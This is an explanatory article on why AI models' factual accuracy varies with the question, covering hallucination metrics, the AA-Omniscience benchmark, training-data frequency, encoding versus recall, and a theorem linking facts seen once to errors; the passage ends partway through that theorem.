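# Why the accuracy of AI answers depends on the question, and how a system could tell when it is likely to be wrong

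## How AI systems answer factual questions and how their reliability is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then to answer questions. Many people use them to look up facts, but the accuracy of the answers varies widely with the question. A leading model almost always names the capital of a large country correctly, but it may misstate the outcome of an obscure court case in the same fluent, assured prose. Researchers call a plausible false statement given as fact a hallucination. The second International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, found that factual recall had improved since the previous edition but that leading models still give "confident but incorrect answers at significant rates", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public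 services*.

The accuracy of an AI answer depends in large part on how many documents state the fact, how recently the fact changed, and whether sources agree about it. The capital of Australia has one stable answer, Canberra, which many documents state. The birth date of a private person whose name appears in a single newspaper obituary is just as definite, but almost nothing in print records it. Plenty of documents name a country's transport minister, but many predate the last reshuffle. Credible sources disagree about whether voter-ID laws, which require people to show identification before they vote, lower turnout.

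### Answers from training and answers from documents

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, an algorithm gradually changes these numbers so that the model assigns higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents. Later stages teach the model to answer questions helpfully, but most of its factual content comes from pretraining.

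A closed-book answer, meaning one that the model produces from training alone, is a likely continuation of the question, not a fact retrieved from an entry with a source attached. For the capital of Australia, nearly all the probability falls on Canberra. For the person in the obituary, the training text contained the date once or not at all, so the probability may spread over many dates. The model will still give one of them, unless later training has made "I don't know" more likely, and that date will read as smoothly as "Canberra" does. The minister question can go wrong because the training text contains nothing after a date known as the knowledge cutoff (and often little from the months before it), so the likeliest name may belong to someone who has left office. For voter ID, the training text contains several answers, and the model's response depends on their mixture and on how the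 developer trained it to handle disputes.

In retrieval, the system sends a query to a search engine or database and adds the returned documents to the text the model continues when it writes its answer. The model's parameters stay the same. A recent government web page can lead the model to give the current minister's name instead of last year's, and an obituary, if the search finds one, can supply a date that the model could not have produced reliably on its own.

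Each step can also go wrong. The system may not search at all, the query may miss the relevant pages, the page may be outdated or wrong, and the model may misread it. Writing a good query also takes some stored knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch announcement of a benchmark described below, gives the example of a user asking about "MCP", a standard for connecting models to software tools. A model without the background knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" when the user means "Model Context Protocol". The choice of sources matters too. Stanford HAI's *Reading today's headlines through AI* describes a study of six commercial chatbots answering questions about the news in several regions. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia most, and nine of their ten most-cited domains were mainly in English, although only one of the six BBC regional services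 in the study publishes in English. Even a search that works perfectly can return documents that contradict each other, as it does for the voter-ID question.

So closed-book reliability still matters for systems that can search, because it affects what they search for and determines whether their answers are right when they do not search.

### Five measures, worked through for one invented model

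Suppose a model is asked 100 factual questions. It answers 60 correctly and 20 incorrectly. Another 4 answers are partial, meaning accurate but not detailed enough, and the remaining 16 are "I don't know."

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, here 60%. Abstention means declining to answer, and the abstention rate is 16%. The net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and counts everything else as zero:

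net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions = 60 − 20 = 40

It runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. The hallucination rate, in the sense that has become common on leaderboards, looks only at the questions that the model failed to get right and gives the share of these on which it produced a wrong answer:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + abstained) = 20 / 40 = 50%

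A hallucination rate of 50% means that when the model lacks the right answer, it gives a false one half the time. The name could suggest that half of all the model's answers are false, but this model gave 80 answers that were plainly right or plainly wrong, and 20 of them, a quarter, were wrong.

If the same model guesses on the 16 questions where it had abstained and gets 2 right, its accuracy rises to 62%. But its wrong answers also rise to 34, its net score drops from 40 to 28, and its hallucination rate rises to 34 out of 38, or 89%. A ranking by accuracy alone would put the guessing version first, which gives developers a reason to train models to guess.

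Measuring calibration also requires a stated confidence for each answer. Say the model stated 90% confidence in 50 of its 84 full or partial answers, and 45 of these were right. Those answers are well calibrated, since 45 out of 50 is 90%. Say it stated 70% confidence in the other 34, but only 15 of them, or 44%, were right. The model was badly overconfident in that group. Calibration is separate from accuracy, so a model that is right 30% of the time and always states 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though most of its answers are wrong.

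### The AA-Omniscience benchmark

The most detailed public record of these measures comes from AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped those that were ambiguous, too easy or tied to the wording of one document. For instance, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020.

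The models answer closed-book, without search or other tools. They are instructed to reply with just the answer, and to make it clear if they do not know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Ordinary users seldom add such an instruction, so models may well guess more often in everyday use than in this test. A second model compares each reply with the reference answer. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain, the grader counts the reply as an abstention.

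A right answer adds one point and a wrong answer deducts one. A model that is right with probability *p* therefore gains 2*p* − 1 points on average by answering, so answering is worthwhile only when *p* is above one half. Jackson and colleagues concede that the penalty has an odd consequence, since a system that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth among the 36 models in their first round. They suggest that a later version might deduct only half a point. The model that refused most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

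That hypothetical fourth place reflects how poor the results were in November 2025, when all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5 (high), the version set to reason longer before answering, tied for the best accuracy at 39%. But with a hallucination rate of 81%, it was wrong on about 49 questions in every 100. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, 36%, but led the ranking with a net score of 4.8 because it abstained more.

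Scores then climbed quickly. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis at one point ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with a score of 33, and later ranked Claude Fable 5 first with a score of 43 and an accuracy of 65%. Part of the rise came from a change in grading. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated how it grades several tests, including AA-Omniscience, and reported slightly higher scores as a result.

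In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that were too easy to separate current models, along with the 600 it had published earlier, then added new questions and repaired faulty ones. The company warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Models scored 2 points lower on average, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and Claude Opus 5.5 led with a net score of 48. By early December Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the lead at its maximum effort setting. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives it an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Both leading scores come from version 1.1, so the change of questions does not explain the 19-point rise in under six weeks.

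Fable 5.2's hallucination rate can be calculated from those two figures. If 79 answers in 100 are right and the net score is 67, then 12 are wrong. Those 12 are 57% of the 21 questions the model did not get right. Because the published numbers are rounded, the true rate could differ, but it must lie between about 51% and 63%. The same calculation gives 59% for the model's second-highest effort setting (78% right, 65 points) and 57% for its third-highest (77% right, 64 points). So the model at the top of the ranking still gives a false answer to more than half of the questions it does not get right.

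| Model | Version | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 questions* | Wrong share of right and wrong answers* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | −10* | 81% | 49 | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 4.8 | 48% | 31 | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | −6* | 26% | 22 | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 43 | 63%* | 22 | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1.1 | 79% | 67 | 57%* | 12 | 13% |

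*Calculated from the published figures with the formulas above.*

The last column is closest to what a user experiences, and it does not follow the hallucination rate. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had one of the lowest hallucination rates at launch and GPT-5 (high) had one of the highest, yet a definite answer from either was more likely to be wrong than right. Haiku abstained often, but it answered so few questions correctly that most of its definite answers were still wrong. Fable 5.2 is the reverse case. It abstains on only a minority of the questions it cannot get right, but there are few such questions.

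An update can also improve a model on one measure and worsen it on another. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. Its score rose because its gains in accuracy outweighed its extra errors.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, both have hallucination rates of about 4%, the lowest on version 1.1. Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. A model that makes hardly any errors has a net score close to its accuracy, so the two Gemini models can be no more than about 66% accurate. If one of them answered 65 of 100 questions correctly, it would give one or two wrong answers and leave about a third of the questions without a full answer, compared with 12 wrong answers and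 9 questions without a full answer for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 would still have the higher net score, but the Gemini model would be the better choice if a wrong answer does the user more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. If the Gemini model's accuracy is below 65%, that break-even point is higher.

The Fable scores are labeled "fallback", which means that another model answers some of the questions in Fable's place. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions for Claude Fable 5. The scores therefore reflect the two-model product that customers get, but they are a less direct measure of Fable's own recall.

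### Differences between subjects

At launch, no model led in every domain. Jackson and colleagues found Claude 4.1 Opus ahead in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Claude 4.1 Opus led overall, so a hospital that chose its model by overall rank would not have had the most reliable one for health.

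These comparisons rank models within a domain. They cannot show whether models are more reliable on law than on medicine, because Artificial Analysis scales the published scores separately for each domain, from the best model to the worst. Comparing raw scores across domains would also be doubtful, because the agent selected questions for difficulty, and a low score in one domain might only mean that its questions were harder.

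The contrast between recalling facts and reasoning is firmer. HLE-Diamond, a refined edition of the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, has 500 questions of each type. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge half. The two halves may not be equally hard for people, but the gap is consistent with how models answer without looking anything up. A model can work out a conclusion by reasoning, but no amount of reasoning will recover a birth date that training did not store in its parameters.

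### Questions outside the benchmark

The questions in AA-Omniscience resemble only one of the four example questions, the one about the obituary. They are meant to test facts that only an expert would know, which rules out the capital of Australia, and to have a single correct answer, which rules out voter ID and turnout. The benchmark favours up-to-date sources, but fewer than 2% of its original questions first became answerable in 2025, the year it launched, so it hardly tests whether a model's facts are out of date. A high net score is evidence of a model's reliability on rare, stable, undisputed facts, and may not carry over to other kinds.

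For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Fact checkers scored the replies by hand for whether they were accurate and current, whether they included sources and caveats, and whether the same question got the same answer from day to day. AA-Omniscience puts each question to a model only once, so it cannot detect inconsistent answers.

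Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive topics. The errors were the kind that a test of rare facts would miss. Some chatbots presented outdated figures or policies as current. Several described rules that apply in one of the UK's four nations as if they applied in all four.

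## How often a fact appears in the training text

The frequency of a fact is the number of training documents that state it. A few facts, such as the capital of Australia, appear in a huge number of documents, while far more appear in only a handful. Researchers also call these rare facts long-tail facts because they form a long, low tail on a graph that orders facts by frequency.

How often a fact appears can differ from how famous its subject is. A film star may appear in a million documents, only two of which name the star's primary school, so the school is a rare fact. A village chess club might appear in only 40 documents, but if 35 of them name the village, the club's location is the more frequent fact. Many studies still use fame as a stand-in for frequency because anyone can look up how many people viewed a Wikipedia page, whereas the leading AI companies keep most of their training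 text secret.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, avoided that stand-in by working mainly with models whose training text is public. They first ran an entity linker over 2.1 terabytes of text. An entity linker finds the names of people, places and things and links each to an identifier, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. For every entity, the program stored a list of the documents that mention it. The run took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

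They then ran the linker over two public collections of questions and answers, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", it finds Dante in the question and Florence in the answer. Any training document that mentions both counts as relevant. The team asked the models the questions, grouped the questions by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), and plotted the average accuracy for each group.

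Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents in the training text. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The pattern was the same for GPT-Neo, another model family, and for Natural Questions, another set of questions.

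The count is only a rough measure of frequency, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. Kandpal and colleagues took 300 questions and read one relevant document for each. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something useful, and the rest did not help. A count of ten therefore means, on average, that three or four documents state the fact. The team also dropped every question with no relevant documents, because they thought the linker had probably made a mistake. As a result, the curve does not cover facts that are missing from the training text.

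They also counted the documents that mention the question's subject, whether or not they mention the answer, as a measure of the subject's fame. Across all questions, accuracy rose with this count too. But the relationship disappeared among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. Fame had seemed to predict accuracy because famous subjects tend to appear in more documents with everything else, including the answer.

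### Evidence that the documents cause the accuracy

Models might do worse on questions about rare facts because those questions are harder, not because the facts are rare. To check this, Kandpal and colleagues looked at human annotators' accuracy on Natural Questions. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models were least accurate. This suggests that questions about rare facts are not confusing or badly worded. But the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their accuracy is little evidence of whether the facts are hard to remember.

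A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence. The team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web pages. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band and deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the collection. They then trained a second model of the same size on the rest. The second model was significantly less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had only a few, and the deletion made little difference there.

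The second model also went through 30% fewer training steps, which made it slightly weaker in general and may explain a small part of the drop. The team deleted either all the relevant documents for a question or none of them, so the experiment shows that the documents supply the answers but not how much each additional document helps. The evidence for how accuracy changes between ten and 10,000 relevant documents is still correlational.

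### Bigger models, more data and retrieval

Larger models do better on rare facts, but the gains are slow. In the BLOOM family, each tenfold increase in the number of parameters added about the same number of percentage points to accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. A straight line fitted to accuracy against the logarithm of the number of parameters accounted for 98% of the variation (R² = 0.98). Kandpal and colleagues extended this line and estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people or a strong specialised system. Their introduction gives a lower figure, 10^15, but even that is several hundred times the size of the largest open models of 2026.

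*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests whether an extrapolation from one 2022 model family is too pessimistic, given how much developers have improved their training methods since then. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and put them to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy again rose with the logarithm of size, with an R² of 0.91. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer models were no better than older ones of the same size, within the precision of the data. Li's explanation is that better methods can fit reasoning skills into fewer parameters, but a fact such as the year a university contest began can't be derived from anything else, so it has to be stored separately.

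More training text may not help much either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections that different groups had assembled in different ways, and found that mostly the same facts were common or rare in each, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. Another crawl of the web would mostly add documents about facts that are already common.

Retrieval was far more effective. When the team put the Wikipedia passage containing the answer before the question, the GPT-Neo models became much more accurate, especially on rare facts. They now did slightly worse on frequent facts than on rare ones, as the human annotators had. In a more realistic version, a standard ranking program called BM25 chose three Wikipedia paragraphs by matching their words to those in the question. Accuracy again improved at every frequency, and most of all on rare facts, though BM25 was a little less likely to find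 the right paragraph for those.

In these tests, the systems searched Wikipedia for answers it was known to contain, so the results may overstate how much searching helps with facts that are hard to find anywhere.

### Frequency and specificity

A model can learn one fact better than another even when both appear in the same number of documents. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Scaling* that learning also depends on how exclusively the subject and the answer go together, which they call specificity. In their example, the location of NVIDIA's headquarters is easier to learn than the location of Apple's, because the word "Apple" appears in so many unrelated contexts.

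Their predictor combines the two properties. Let P(s) be the share of documents that mention the subject, P(o) the share that mention the answer, and P(s,o) the share that mention both. Then

I(s,o) = P(s,o) × log₂ [ P(s,o) / (P(s) × P(o)) ]

The fraction in square brackets compares how often subject and answer actually appear together with how often they would do so by chance. Take a collection of one million documents and two invented facts, the village where a minor chess player was born and the town where a well-known singer went to school:

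| | Chess player and village | Singer and town |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that mention the subject | 125 | 10,000 |
| Documents that mention the answer | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Documents that mention both | 100 | 100 |
| Shared documents expected by chance | 0.125 | 50 |
| Actual count divided by chance | 800 | 2 |
| I(s,o) | 0.00096 | 0.00010 |

Both facts have a frequency of 100, so Kandpal and colleagues' method would treat them alike. But most documents about the chess player mention the village, while only one in a hundred documents about the singer mentions the town. The value of I is almost ten times higher for the chess player.

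Values of I vary enormously from fact to fact, so Jiang and colleagues take the logarithm of I and rescale the results to run from 0 to 1. They call the outcome MI, after mutual information, the quantity in information theory on which it is based. If log₂ I happened to range from −18 to −8 across a whole set of facts, the chess player's fact would get an MI of 0.80 and the singer's 0.47. The last step brings in the model's size Φ, measured in parameters, to give size-dependent mutual information:

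SMI = MI^(1 + 1/log₂ Φ)

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power slightly above 1 makes it a little smaller. The power gets closer to 1 as the model grows, so larger models receive slightly higher scores. The singer's fact scores 0.460 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.462 for one with 176 billion.

The team tested the score on 12,671 facts of 15 types, such as birthplaces and headquarters, with 24 models of 14 million to 176 billion parameters. They asked each model about each fact in 20 phrasings, 20 times per phrasing. Then they grouped facts with similar scores and, for each model, fitted a straight line to the groups' average accuracy. R² was above 0.7 for every model with more than 1 billion parameters. For Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, it was 0.86, compared with 0.60 for a predictor based only on the number of shared documents. The gap was much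 larger among the fifth of facts with the fewest shared documents, where R² was 0.76 for the score and 0.05 for the other predictor. Specificity accounts for nearly all of the improvement, since leaving out the size term lowers Pythia-12B's overall R² only from 0.856 to 0.853.

These high values describe averages over groups of facts. Predictions for individual facts were much less accurate. For Pythia-12B, the mean squared error was 0.075, or a typical error of about 27 percentage points, which is only slightly better than the 30 points for the plain document count. Anyone using frequency to predict whether a model will get a particular question wrong would face errors of that size.

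Accuracy also levelled off, reaching only 53% to 63% even for the facts with the highest scores in the four models for which Jiang and colleagues plotted the results. They take this as evidence of a limit on how much a model can retain from pretraining alone. The design of the test probably exaggerates this limit. Some of the 20 phrasings are strange, such as a statement that a person's "cradle was in" a place, and the grading accepts only one answer. For "Paris is located in", the expected answer is Europe. Paris and Europe appear together in about 3.8 million passages, yet accuracy was 4%. A model is more likely to continue with "France", which hardly shows that it failed to retain the fact. By contrast, accuracy was 66% for the headquarters of Csepel SC, a sports club that appears in only 398 passages, 172 of which mention Budapest, the expected answer.

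### Storing a fact and recalling it

Document counts and SMI both predict whether a model will answer correctly. When it answers incorrectly, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to produce it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a Google Research study. They call storing a fact in the model's parameters "encoding" and producing a stored fact without cues "recall". They tested 13 models on their benchmark, WikiProfile, which has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

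The test for whether a model encodes a fact recreates the setting in which the fact probably appeared during pretraining. The model receives the opening of a Wikipedia article, typically about 100 words, cut off just before the answer. For example, one passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money and breaks off after the words "along with bassist". If the model continues with "Bobby Paterson", that counts as a sign that it encodes the fact. Models trained for conversation do not always continue a text naturally, so a second version replaces the unfinished sentence with a question. Each model answers eight times, and it passes if more than half of its gradable answers to either version are right.

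In the recall test, the model does not see the passage. Two differently worded questions ask for the bassist, and two more name the bassist and ask for the band. To pass, the model must answer each of the four correctly more than half the time. Models can take the recall test with or without "thinking", which means generating intermediate text before the final answer. The encoding test always runs without thinking, so that a model cannot work out a fact it has not stored.

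The table gives the percentage of facts in each category for two of the strongest models and three sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of smaller open models. The last column covers facts that a model failed to reproduce in the encoding test but could answer questions about after thinking.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, never recalled | Encoded, recalled only with thinking | Encoded, recalled directly | Answered without encoding |
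|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95% to 98% of the facts. They encode but fail to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts without thinking, and 11% to 12% with thinking. By contrast, the smallest Gemma model never encoded most of the facts.

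Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from how they are defined. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests with many cues, but it counts as recalling the fact only if it passes all four tests with hardly any cues, two of which ask about the fact in reverse. Of the facts that GPT-5 encodes, it directly recalls about 65% when both directions count, 83% when only the ordinary direction counts, and 74% when only the reverse does. Someone who asks only in the ordinary direction, such as for a band's bassist but never for a bassist's band, will see about half as many failures as the 65% figure implies.

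Even so, 17% of encoded facts is a lot to miss on ordinary questions. The results on reverse questions also support the idea that the models have stored the missing facts. When Calderon and colleagues gave the models four answers to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than ordinary ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. A model that had stored no link from the bassist to the band should have struggled with multiple choice too.

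The team also compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the unpopular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the unpopular ones, a gap of more than 21 points. This suggests that when a strong model gets an unpopular Wikipedia fact wrong, it has usually stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that page views, which measure how well known a subject is, are an imperfect stand-in for how often a fact appears, and they expect a more direct measure to produce wider gaps.

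### How thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking recovers 40% to 65% of the facts that a model encodes but cannot recall directly, if the model was trained to think. It recovers only 5% to 15% of the facts that a model does not encode, or up to 20% by another figure in the paper. Thinking also helps most with the facts that are hardest to recall directly. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 20 points on facts from unpopular pages and 11 points on facts from popular ones, which cut the gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

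Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded. Thinking made the specially trained models right more consistently, which would not happen if it only made their answers more varied, so that one was occasionally right. Nor do the models seem to derive the answers from other facts, because a question such as the name of a bassist requires no reasoning, and the gains fall mostly on facts the models had already encoded. The figure for unencoded facts rests on few cases, roughly 40 for Gemini 3 Pro and 100 for GPT-5, and the encoding test may have missed some facts that the models had encoded.

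Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two mechanisms by which thinking improves accuracy on factual questions. One is extra computation. They replaced the thinking text of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 21% to 26% on a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, and from 46% to 55% on a second set. One copy of the sentence helped less than many, so switching the model into its thinking mode does not explain all of the benefit. On the first set, the gains grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then shrank, and no amount of filler did as well as real thinking.

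The rest of the benefit comes from related facts, which a model tends to mention when it thinks about a factual question. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in front of the question with thinking switched off. This list alone recovered most of the improvement. The result fits well with the encoding test, where related facts also helped the model produce the missing one. But when a model thinks, it has to generate those facts itself, and some will be false. When its thinking contained an invented fact, its final answer was substantially more likely to be wrong.

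Further training can have a similar effect. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for correct answers, can make the model directly recall facts that it previously produced only rarely. The training added no new facts, and it worked only when the model already occasionally gave the right answer.

### Why small models miss rare material

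The Google study and the earlier work on frequency conflict less than they seem to. Kandpal and colleagues showed that models answer questions about rare facts badly, but their experiments could not distinguish whether a model had failed to store a fact or failed to recall it. Deleting the documents that contain a fact from the training text prevents the model from storing it, so the model cannot recall it either. A fact that appears in many documents also appears in many wordings and contexts, so a question about it is more likely to resemble one of them. Frequency could therefore improve recall even among facts that a model has stored.

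The studies also tested different models. The largest that Kandpal and colleagues tested date from 2022. WikiProfile's results for small models largely fit the older explanation, in which storage is the main problem. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the difference in encoding between popular and unpopular pages is much larger than in the leading models.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) suggest why small models might never store rare material, however long they train. They studied tasks rather than facts. Their mathematical analysis uses a simplified network with room for a fixed number of features, the patterns from which the network computes its answers. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature reduces the error on that task. The best network of a given size keeps the features with the highest utility.

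Suppose one task makes up 95% of the training examples and another makes up 5%, and the successive features of each task reduce its error by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by each task's share of the examples, the common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features learns only features of the common task, and it needs room for a fifth to learn anything about the rare one. More data in the same proportions would not change the ranking.

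Because of this competition, a small network repeatedly learns and forgets the rare task during training. Each rare example shifts the parameters in a useful direction, but updates from common tasks undo the shift before the next rare example arrives. A larger network has already learned the common tasks well, so they cause only weak updates. More of the shift from each rare example survives, and the next one builds on it.

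Huang and colleagues checked this in real language models by training OLMo, an open family of models, at sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They mixed artificial tasks into the ordinary text, including one that required the model to work out a hidden ordering of 100 arbitrary tokens. They varied the rate of these examples from about 1,000 in each batch of training data to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks at low rates, and they could also solve examples they had not seen in training. The models learned the task less well when the team supplied 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in each batch, although the total was the same.

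The results carry over to facts only by analogy, because a hidden ordering follows a rule that a model can apply to new cases and a birth date does not. The team also did not test models above 4 billion parameters or extremely low frequencies. Still, the mechanism would explain the pattern in the Gemma models, and it implies that a model must see a fact repeatedly to learn it. A fact that appears only once gives the model no later example to build on, and a separate mathematical argument puts a lower bound on the errors that such facts cause.

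### Whether Wikipedia facts are rare enough

Researchers still disagree about how obscure a fact can be and still be stored by the largest models, and the answer affects where developers should look for improvement. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a summary of the Google study for general readers, suggests that future gains may come less from larger models or more data than from better use of what models already store. Li's results suggest that larger models could still help, because accuracy on obscure facts was still rising with the number of parameters in the largest models tested.

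WikiProfile cannot settle this, because its facts are not very rare. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that there would be something to measure even in small models. They took the facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, a source they expect developers to favour when assembling training text. Even the least-viewed fifth of these articles belong to an encyclopedia that other websites copy and cite. The researchers describe the facts as relatively prominent and warn that the findings may not extend to other kinds of text. The finding that the best models encode 95% to 98% of facts therefore applies only to reasonably prominent ones. The share for facts in general is unknown, and probably much lower.

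Tests with material from other sources have given mixed results. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,094 questions built from web pages that a standard quality filter had rejected, and which developers would therefore be less likely to use in training. The strongest models failed completely on only 2% to 3% of the questions, while the smallest failed on most of them. But the pages were more obscure than the facts they contained. One question asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth, and questions were kept only if authoritative public sources, such as Wikipedia, supported their answers. The result therefore doesn't prove that large models store almost everything.

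Some of Li's hardest questions are about computer scientists whose work has only 10 to 50 citations. The answer must give the person's specialism and one real paper, system, employer or co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not answer these reliably. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes an encyclopedia that language models wrote from memory, in which 43% of the subjects have no Wikipedia article. Of the claims about those subjects that the researchers could check against selected websites, 57.6% were true. Leading models evidently store a good deal that Wikipedia leaves out, but they are much less reliable on subjects it doesn't cover.

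Neither result shows whether the models never stored the facts they got wrong or stored them but could not recall them. Li assumes that storage is the limit, but measures only whether the answers are right. To find out, researchers would need to run an encoding test on facts from outside Wikipedia, using a large model whose training text is public so that they could count the documents that mention each fact. Until then, there is a strong case that recall is the main obstacle for facts like the bassist's name, but this is unproven for facts like the date in the obituary.

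## The argument that facts seen only once must produce errors

A developer can count the birth dates that appear exactly once in a model's training text, even though it cannot list every date that is missing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this count sets a minimum error rate for certain models. Their *Nature* paper extends a theorem from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which did not cover questions or abstentions. Both results apply to models that have been pretrained but not yet trained to answer helpfully or to say "I don't know".

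### From judging statements to producing them

The argument starts with a test in which a model judges whether statements are true. Half of the statements come from the training text, which Kalai and colleagues assume is free of errors. The other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A model that only generates text can still take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Kalai and colleagues treat the model as accepting a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements.

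Let err be the share of false statements in the text that the model generates, and let err_iiv be its error rate on the test (the letters stand for "is it valid"). Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated, in a sense explained below. There are usually far more plausible falsehoods than truths, so |V|/|E| is small.

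The factor of two arises because half of the test is training text and half is false statements, and it applies to both kinds of mistake. If the model accepts a false statement, that statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the model rejects true statements that account for a tenth of the training text, they make up a twentieth of the test. When the model is calibrated, about a tenth of its own output also consists of statements below the threshold. Hardly any of that tenth can be true, because there are few true statements and each has a tiny probability. So nearly a tenth of the model's output is false, about twice its error on the test.

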